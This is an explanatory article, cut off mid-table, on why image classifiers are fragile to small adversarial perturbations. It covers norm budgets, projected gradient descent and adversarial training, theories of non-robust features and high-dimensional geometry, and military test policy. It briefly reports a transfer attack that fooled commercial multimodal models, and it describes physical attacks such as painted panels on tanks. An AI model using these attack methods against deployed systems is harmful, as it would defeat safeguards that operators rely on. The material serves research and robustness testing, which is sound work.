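# What fragility to small perturbations shows about image classifiers: non-robust features, natural shifts and physical attacks

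## The claim and what it would take to support it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "truck" or "ostrich", to a picture. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs and make few mistakes on new photographs of the same sort. But someone can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it.

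One explanation for classifiers' fragility to small perturbations is that they rely on brittle pixel patterns that people do not use. If so, a new camera or landscape might disturb the same patterns, and an opponent might exploit them with paint or printed panels. Armed forces have a practical interest in whether these two inferences hold, because testing a classifier with small digital changes is much cheaper than testing it in the field.

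The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made the network give that label. They could make AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label photographs of different things "ostrich". Over 64 images, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

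Random noise of similar size to an adversarial change has almost no effect. On handwritten digits, a small network misread none of the images after noise of size 0.1 but all of them after adversarial changes that averaged 0.058, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. The second network's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of digit networks, and some examples fooled even networks trained on entirely separate images. That made it hard to dismiss the errors as accidents of a single training run. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts".

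The weakness persists in newer models. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported a transfer attack that succeeded in an average of 66.7% of attempts on five commercial models that take both images and text, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

### Measuring a small change

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a list of the same length that is added to the image, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared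 changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. A norm-bounded (Lp) perturbation is one whose size stays under a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon).

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps out of 255. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, so this change is about three and a half times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget can move a single colour value by half its range, which is about sixteen times what the L-infinity budget allows. Resistance under one norm therefore does not guarantee resistance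 under the other.

Neither norm tracks human perception closely. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm. The budget also rests on the assumption that the correct label stays the same everywhere inside it, which is mostly true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original label, so a perfect score is probably not the right target.

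In practice, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation budget. This is an upper bound on the share it would classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget, since a better attack might succeed where the last one failed. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a network of useful size, and the gap can be large. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argued that a score from any fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that one expects the attack to find the adversarial examples that exist. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, and accepts outside attempts to find stronger ones.

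The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the correct label, and the gradient of that loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the loss go up. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats. With x′ for the current image, y for the correct label, θ for the model's parameters, α for the step size and Π for the pulling back, one step is

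x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y) ) ).

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were close together, which suggests that attacks using only the gradient will rarely do much better, though PGD could have missed a rare point with much higher loss.

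The same work set out adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed, at each step, to raise the model's loss. As an optimisation problem it reads

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on whatever images the attack has just produced. Take away the inner maximum and what remains is the recipe for a standard model, one trained for accuracy alone with no step meant to make it robust.

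In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard ones. The most robust adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255. It scores 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model.

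### Other ways an image can change

Norm-bounded perturbations are one of four kinds of change that this subject tends to run together. Suppose a drone carries a classifier that labels vehicles seen from above. (The cases that follow are invented illustrations.)

A norm-bounded perturbation requires control of the pixels. For example, an attacker who has broken into the link between camera and classifier could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps so that the classifier labels a tank as a truck.

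A common corruption is a synthetic, untargeted degradation such as noise, blur or fog. For example, a tester might add simulated fog to existing photos of tanks to imitate bad weather. The tester doesn't choose the fog to cause an error, so RobustBench averages accuracy over corruption types and severities instead of searching for the worst one.

In a natural distribution shift, the images are real and unmodified, but they differ from the training images because they come from new places, cameras or viewpoints. The drone's classifier might be trained on summer photographs of desert roads and then used over a snowy forest.

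Finally, a tank crew might bolt a printed panel to the turret. This is a physical attack, which causes misclassification by changing an object or scene rather than the digital image. The crew cannot set individual pixels, and the panel has to work at distances and in light they do not control. But it can be as large and conspicuous as they like if no human analyst is watching the same feed.

Gilmer and colleagues criticized much of the early research on this last point. In 2018, they looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found none. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can put a bag over it or knock it down. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) has since described a case that does fit, in which people trust a commercial model's account of a picture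 because they see nothing wrong with the picture. The tank crew, like the stop sign's attacker, doesn't seem to need an indistinguishable change.

### Average-case and worst-case testing

The usual way to test a classifier is to run it on a random sample of images and count the errors. This estimates how often the model will err on images drawn in the same way, but not on images that an opponent chooses. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure, but an adversary may be able to search for one directly.

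A system can perform well on average and still have this kind of weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) studies programs that play the board game Go far better than people do but were vulnerable to an adversary's strategy simple enough for people to understand and copy.

The distinction matters for weapons testing policy as well as for statistics. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires confidence that a system will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A random sample of test images, however large, cannot by itself provide the confidence the directive requires. A digital perturbation test at least searches for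 the worst case, and it takes little effort because the RobustBench software can run the whole evaluation from one function call, given the model and a set of labelled images. A trial of painted vehicles requires vehicles, aircraft and a range, and it must be repeated when the software changes.

Robust accuracy is only partly a worst-case measure. The attack searches for the worst allowed perturbation of each test image, but the score is an average over randomly drawn images. An attacker may also be able to choose the starting image. In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits an unmodified image and hopes the model gets it wrong. Adversarial training often raises the error rate on unmodified images, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

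How to weigh accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on attacked ones depends on how often an attacker is present and what the attacker can do. In Bunzel's figures, the best standard model scores 99.5% on ordinary images, while the most robust one scores 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.28% on attacked ones. If we assume that the standard model fails on every attacked image, the robust model makes fewer errors overall once attacked images exceed about 7% of the total. This threshold holds only for attackers who stay within 8/255, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and doesn't apply to physical attacks such as those using a tarpaulin.

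Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, added a partial dissent to it. He argued that simply counting errors is the wrong way to measure security, because an error that is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models is far more useful to an attacker than a scattered one. Small-perturbation errors often have those properties, but experiments are needed to show whether they keep them outside the computer.

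### Four claims that can fail separately

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known statement of the brittle-patterns view. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if, on average, that number correlates with the correct label in ordinary data, and a useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. Training for accuracy alone rewards any useful feature, robust or not, and doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over other equally useful features. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data will pick up similar non-robust features.

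To get from there to a conclusion about weapons takes four claims:

1. The fragility comes from predictive but brittle patterns in the data.
2. People do not use those patterns.
3. Natural shifts disturb the same patterns, so robustness to norm-bounded perturbations predicts robustness to natural shifts.
4. Physical attackers exploit the same patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues argue for the first two. The other two extend these and can be false even if the first two are true. In that case, a tester would learn from a digital test how the classifier handles an intruder on the data link, but very little about how it handles snow or painted panels.

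For claim 1, a mathematical model can show that brittle, predictive features are enough to produce the fragility in an invented dataset, but not that photographs resemble that dataset. A controlled experiment can test real images by isolating the suspect patterns, training a new model on them alone and testing it on ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues did using images that look mislabelled. Success would establish that the patterns exist and that models can use them. It would not establish how much of the fragility they account for, and Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out other causes.

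Claim 2 calls for comparisons with human vision. People still name the original object in a perturbed image, but this is weak evidence, because a pattern could influence their judgment without deciding it. A better test is to make people choose between labels and check whether the perturbation makes them slightly more likely to choose the one the attacker wanted. Showing that people can also be fooled does not refute claim 2. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that human judgment is not adversarially robust, using the example of mules painted to look like zebras, but the stripes are a large, visible feature that people do use to recognize zebras.

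Claim 3 is about both prediction and cause, which need different evidence. To test prediction, a survey can measure many models on both kinds of test and look for a correlation. Since a generally better model may score higher on everything, the survey should use effective robustness, meaning accuracy under a shift beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts. To test cause, an experimenter has to intervene by training the same network on the same data with and without adversarial training, then checking whether errors under natural shift fall. Those errors may come from spurious features rather than brittle patterns. A spurious feature, such as background, goes with the label in training data but does not determine it, and it may be large and visible. If the desert-trained classifier has come to associate tanks with sand, it can fail in snow without any brittle pattern contributing.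 *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats perturbations and distribution shifts as separate problems with separate training methods. One would expect a researcher to do this if claim 3 were doubtful, but it is hardly evidence against the claim.

Researchers have long held strong opinions on claim 4. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a model which lacks robustness to Lp perturbations will "almost certainly" lack it under more realistic threats. That would follow if the realistic attacker could do everything the digital one can, but the tank crew has no access to the pixels. Even if the prediction is right, the two attacks may succeed for different reasons, since a panel can work by hiding the gun barrel or by looking like some other object. A successful physical attack is therefore not enough to support claim 4. A better test is whether models trained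 to resist small perturbations also resist the panel by more than their ordinary accuracy would explain.

Nearly all of these tests use everyday photographs. Radar images are formed differently and contain different patterns, so the four claims need evidence from military sensors before any of them can count for much in deciding whether to accept a weapon.

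## Mathematical models of why small changes can flip a decision

Nobody can write down the rule that generates photographs, so theorists study invented data. They choose a rule simple enough that they can calculate how a classifier will fail, then compare this with how real networks fail. Most of the models below use a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results into a score, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the score is above or below zero.

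### Many small pushes on one score

In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that neural networks are fragile because they are too close to linear. Researchers had first suspected that the cause was their extreme non-linearity.

For an input x with n values and a list of weights w, the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker with an L-infinity budget ε does best by moving every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

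ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. If the weights have average size m, this comes to εmn. No single value moves by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of values.

Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image a weight of size 0.01. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the score by 0.96. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.017, which is 55 times less. This explains the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 between random noise and adversarial changes of similar size.

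The formula is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. One such model misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised that to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much, and they saw nothing in the perturbation that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

Although neural networks are nonlinear, designers build them from units that behave linearly over much of their range because this makes them easier to train. If the loss is roughly linear near an image, one step should be enough for an attack: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). This is the fast gradient sign method, and projected gradient descent repeats it in smaller steps. In 2014, a single step with ε = 0.1 caused one network to misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images. On an example digit, the network's scores changed along nearly straight lines as the step grew, and the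 wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes. An attacker therefore needs only roughly the right direction. This helps explain why an attack made for one model can work on another, since models trained for the same task tend to end up with similar weights.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that moving in the direction of the attack crosses more boundaries than moving in a random direction. This rules out the strict form of the explanation. However, a class score can still rise at a nearly constant rate across many boundaries, which is enough for the attack to work.

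The linear account supports claim 1, that the fragility comes from predictive but brittle patterns, only if the classifier's weights reflect patterns that really predict the label. A classifier whose weights fit chance patterns in the training data would be just as easy to flip with small changes. The formula has no bearing on the other three claims, about people, natural shifts and physical attackers.

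### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data for which a classifier is right to put small weights on many inputs. Each example has a label y, which is +1 (say, tank) or −1 (truck). One strong feature equals y with probability p, for instance 95%, and −y otherwise. The other features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

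With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging 10,000 independent draws cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean stays at 0.03·y, which is now three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

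Suppose an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This is only 6% of a feature's standard deviation, so no single feature looks unusual. The average now has mean −0.03·y, three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker would have to move the strong feature by more than 1 to flip it.

A more sophisticated classifier does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy on ordinary data has at most δ·p/(1 − p) accuracy under an attack with ε ≥ 2η. With p = 0.95 this limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack. This happens because some tanks and trucks look the same to the classifier. About 5% of ordinary tanks have a strong feature that suggests "truck" and weak features that suggest "tank", but so do about 95% of attacked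 trucks. The classifier has to give them all the same label, and if it calls them tanks to stay accurate on ordinary data, it mislabels nearly all of the attacked trucks.

Tsipras and colleagues also worked out what training would produce for a support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier, when the weak features are slightly stronger than in this example. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on ordinary data but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives a classifier that relies on the strong feature and has accuracy p in both cases. The pattern was similar on real handwritten digits, where the standard linear classifier put weight on even weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold.

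If photographs fit this model, claim 1 would be true. Claim 2, that people do not use these patterns, would still be an assumption, because the model doesn't include people. Claim 3 would depend on how a natural shift moves the weak features. If a new camera raised all 10,000 of them by 0.06 regardless of the label, the classifier would recognize nearly every tank but also call 99.87% of trucks tanks. If the camera moved each feature up or down by 0.06 at random, the average would typically shift by 0.0006, and accuracy would hardly change. Claim 4 would similarly depend on whether a painted pattern could push most of the features the same way, since a tank crew can't adjust them one at a time.

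In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in real photographs. He used the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, who scale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 and measure its usefulness as the average of y·f(x), where f(x) is the feature's value. For a linear feature, Goh showed that an attack lowers this average by ε times the ratio of how far a unit of budget can move the feature to the feature's ordinary spread. In the example above, the attack lowers the usefulness of the weak features' average from 0.95 to −0.95, and that of the strong feature from 0.90 to 0.84.

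Goh broke CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs down into their main patterns of variation and found none that was both useful and non-robust, since the finer patterns were less robust but also less useful. When he added together all the patterns below a certain robustness, each with the sign that matched the labels, the sum was a useful, non-robust feature of the kind Tsipras and colleagues had described.

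He also found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its information about the label comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but said their experiments with images that look mislabelled rule it out.

### Two ways to measure distance

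In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues also modelled the classes as two clouds of points. An input with label y comes from a normal distribution with centre y·μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The best classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the spread, so a direction in which the data hardly vary can get a large weight even if the two centres are close together along it.

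Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier uses two measurements. The first has class centres at ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has centres at ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second separates the classes better because its centres are four standard deviations from zero instead of two. The best weights are 2 for the first measurement and 80 for the second. With these weights, a change of length 0.25, almost all of it in the second measurement, is enough to flip the label of an input at the centre of its class. Flipping the label would take a change of 2 if the classifier used only the first measurement.

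The data supply their own measure of distance, in units of spread, and by that measure a move of 0.25 in the second measurement is huge: five standard deviations. In the L2 norm it is small. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch, and their Theorem 1 puts a number on it. The attacker chooses a change that raises the loss L but pays a price C for its size, where C is at least 1 divided by the smallest variance in Σ. For the model that ordinary training produces, the loss rises by

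L_adv − L = tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

where d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, the rise is smallest when the cloud is equally wide in every direction, so that the data's measure and the L2 norm agree up to scale. With C = 2 and a total variance of 2 over two dimensions, equal variances give a rise of 6. Variances of 1.4 and 0.6 give 36.4, nearly all of it from the narrower direction.

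The formula in Theorem 1 does not contain μ. The loss in this model measures how improbable the whole input is, given its label, so a narrow direction adds to the loss even if it does not help separate the classes. A narrow direction affects the decision only if the two centres also differ along it, so the formula does not give how often decisions flip.

Theorem 2 describes adversarial training, for small enough budgets and in a slightly relaxed form of the problem. The model still learns the true centre μ, but in place of Σ it learns

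Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ shrinks as the budget grows. With no budget, λ is infinite and Σᵣ equals Σ. A larger budget adds more of the identity matrix, which makes narrow directions count as wider than they are. In the invented case, λ = 10 cuts the second weight from 80 to 1.7 and leaves the first at 1.7. The smallest change that flips a central input grows from 0.25 to about 1.5, while accuracy falls from over 99.999% to 98.6%. Robustness does not always have such a price: Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

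This model makes claim 1 precise. It supports claim 2 only to the extent that the L2 norm approximates human vision, which it does poorly. Claims 3 and 4 involve snow and paint, which make large changes in the L2 norm, so a mismatch that matters for small changes need not matter for these larger ones.

### Errors without special features

Another group of models produces fragility without any brittle, predictive patterns. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The label depends only on a point's distance from the centre. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But projected gradient descent along the inner sphere, where the correct label never changes, found errors at an average distance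 of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. A cap that covers even 1% of the surface must therefore reach almost to the equator, which puts it near most other points. If a model has an error rate of μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions, however the model works. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one error in ten million. The three kinds of network that Gilmer and colleagues compared all came close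 to the limit.

The fragility can be avoided even on the spheres. A simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary with unlimited data. With a million training points, more than half of its 500 coefficients were wrong, but it still made no errors on a large random test. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

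Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to pixel values between 0 and 1 and to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of all possible images. With probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

it either mislabels a random image of that class or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε. U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, and it equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over all combinations of pixel values. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%.

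Real images are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. U can then be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding dimensions does not by itself reduce robustness. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels raises the number of dimensions, but the best achievable robustness, relative to the size of the image, stays the same.

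Later researchers measured how concentrated the benchmark datasets are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found a large gap between the theoretical limit on robustness and the most robust models of the time. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under Lp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that the limit for CIFAR-10 is above 93.7% robustness within 8/255. Bunzel reported only 75.28% for the best model in 2026, though nobody knows whether training can find a classifier at the limit. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy small regions of the input space. Natural images probably do, since human vision is robust, and the impossibility theorems do not cover such data.

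*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at different resolutions. As resolution rose, the regions that each class occupied shrank exponentially, which undercuts the theorems. Yet attacks also became easier, and the cause is still unknown.

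Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) offered a different geometric account in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. If images vary in only a few directions within a space of thousands, a classifier can be right about all of them and wrong about inputs very close to them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimensions involved in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Photographs of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions, but the region of inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to the class spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. Most of those inputs look like meaningless noise to a person. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the region spanned over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

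That correlation fits the account but does not show what causes what. In the simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use to explain it, a random point is about 7 away even from a region that fills every dimension. The longest change that an 8/255 budget allows on CIFAR-10 is 1.74, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

If any of these geometric models described photographs, it would explain the fragility without brittle, predictive patterns, and claim 1 would lose much of its support. Claims 3 and 4 could no longer rest on shared patterns that snow or paint disturb, although a general lack of accuracy could still link the different failures.

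### From errors in noise to errors nearby

The strongest theoretical link between small-perturbation fragility and ordinary error comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They start with a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise, an independent random draw with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane at distance d from the image. The noise causes an error only if its component perpendicular to the plane exceeds d. That component is itself a normal draw with standard deviation σ, so the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to

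d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate μ of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. If σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, whatever the size of the image. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 39, or 167 times the distance to the nearest error. A tester who adds this noise sees 99 correct answers out of 100, even though an attacker could cause an error with a change of only 0.23.

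The formula also shows how hard this is to fix. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the L2 budget that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the formula's prediction, so adversarial examples were about as near as the errors in noise implied. The adversarially trained model differed most from the prediction, with errors somewhat further away than expected.

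The predictions can be less accurate for individual pictures. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to a photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

A second result applies to decision boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that for any classifier with an error rate μ below one half in the noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum. All five models that Ford and colleagues tested were close to it, so they could become more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. The theorem covers only perturbations of noisy images.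 For clean images, the evidence linking errors in noise to the distance to the nearest error is experimental.

If the two kinds of error are so closely related, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on common corruptions of CIFAR-10, with these accuracies, in percent, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Corruption | Standard model | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise (σ = 0.1) |
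|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The prediction holds for noise and blur but fails for fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. A drone operator who chose the adversarially trained model for its robustness could get a less accurate classifier in fog.

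Handwritten digits are another exception, because a classifier that resists small perturbations can still perform poorly in noise. One adversarially trained digit classifier resisted them but scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for the standard one. Such a model can become robust by rounding each pixel to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

Measuring accuracy on noisy images is still an easy check on a supposed defence. Ford and colleagues tried this on several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none of them had improved accuracy on noisy images.

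Their account does not require features that are alien to humans. It supports a narrower claim related to claim 3, that robustness to small perturbations goes with robustness to noise and blur. Noise and blur are common corruptions, and neither the theory nor the experiments cover new places or viewpoints.

### What the models cannot settle

Ford and colleagues' account is compatible with the non-robust-features view. The averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' model has a flat boundary, so Ford and colleagues' formula holds exactly for it. The classifier's fragility comes from 10,000 brittle, predictive features, and it is equally correct to describe that fragility as a consequence of the classifier's error rate in noise. A good fit to the formula therefore cannot show whether a network relies on such features, because the formula takes the error rate in noise as given and does not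 explain why the network makes those errors.

The models also do not show how much of the fragility each mechanism causes. A network could rely on brittle, predictive patterns and also make errors unrelated to them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that the feature account does not directly address adversarial examples that neither add nor remove a non-robust feature. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds that the account leaves out how a network represents its features internally, and that packing many features into too few dimensions could be another cause of fragility.

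None of these models distinguishes spurious features from those that determine the label, so they cannot show how adversarial training affects a classifier that associates tanks with sand. Showing that requires a regression model with both kinds of feature. The models also assume the facts about photographs that matter most here, including how many weak patterns the photographs contain and whether a change of season or a coat of paint would shift those patterns together.

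## Training on images that look mislabelled: the non-robust-features experiments

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain brittle but predictive patterns. They altered training photographs so that only certain patterns still correlated with the labels, trained new networks on the altered photographs, and measured how well those networks classified ordinary ones.

### Defining a non-robust feature

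The definitions are for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature f again turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker may add any perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ, such as all changes within an L2 budget. With E for the average over the data:

- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it is useful and E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.
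- f is a useful non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the invented tank-and-truck data, the average of the 10,000 weak features is a useful non-robust feature, while the strong feature is robustly useful with γ = 0.84.

In this framework, a classifier is a linear classifier whose inputs are features. A deep network fits this description if we treat the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features, since its last layer is linear.

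Researchers cannot directly edit such features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues chose what to keep and what to scramble by using trained models.

### Removing the brittle patterns

To build a "robust" training set, they started from an adversarially trained model and wrote g(x) for the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Take a training photograph x of a cat. They picked another training photograph at random, perhaps of a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to make

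‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

as small as possible, where x′ is the adjusted image. They then stored x′ with the label "cat". The robust model responds to x′ much as it does to the cat. Patterns that the robust model ignores should still come from the truck, and since the truck was a random choice, those patterns no longer predict the label. This relies on the assumption that the adjustment leaves alone whatever it is not aimed at.

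As a control, they built a "non-robust" set in the same way with a standard model in place of the robust one. Most of those images still looked like the random starting photograph, so a person would say that they were mislabelled. They then trained a new network on each set in the standard way, without any attack. The CIFAR-10 test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training images and method | Unmodified test images | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
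|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Robust set, standard training | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
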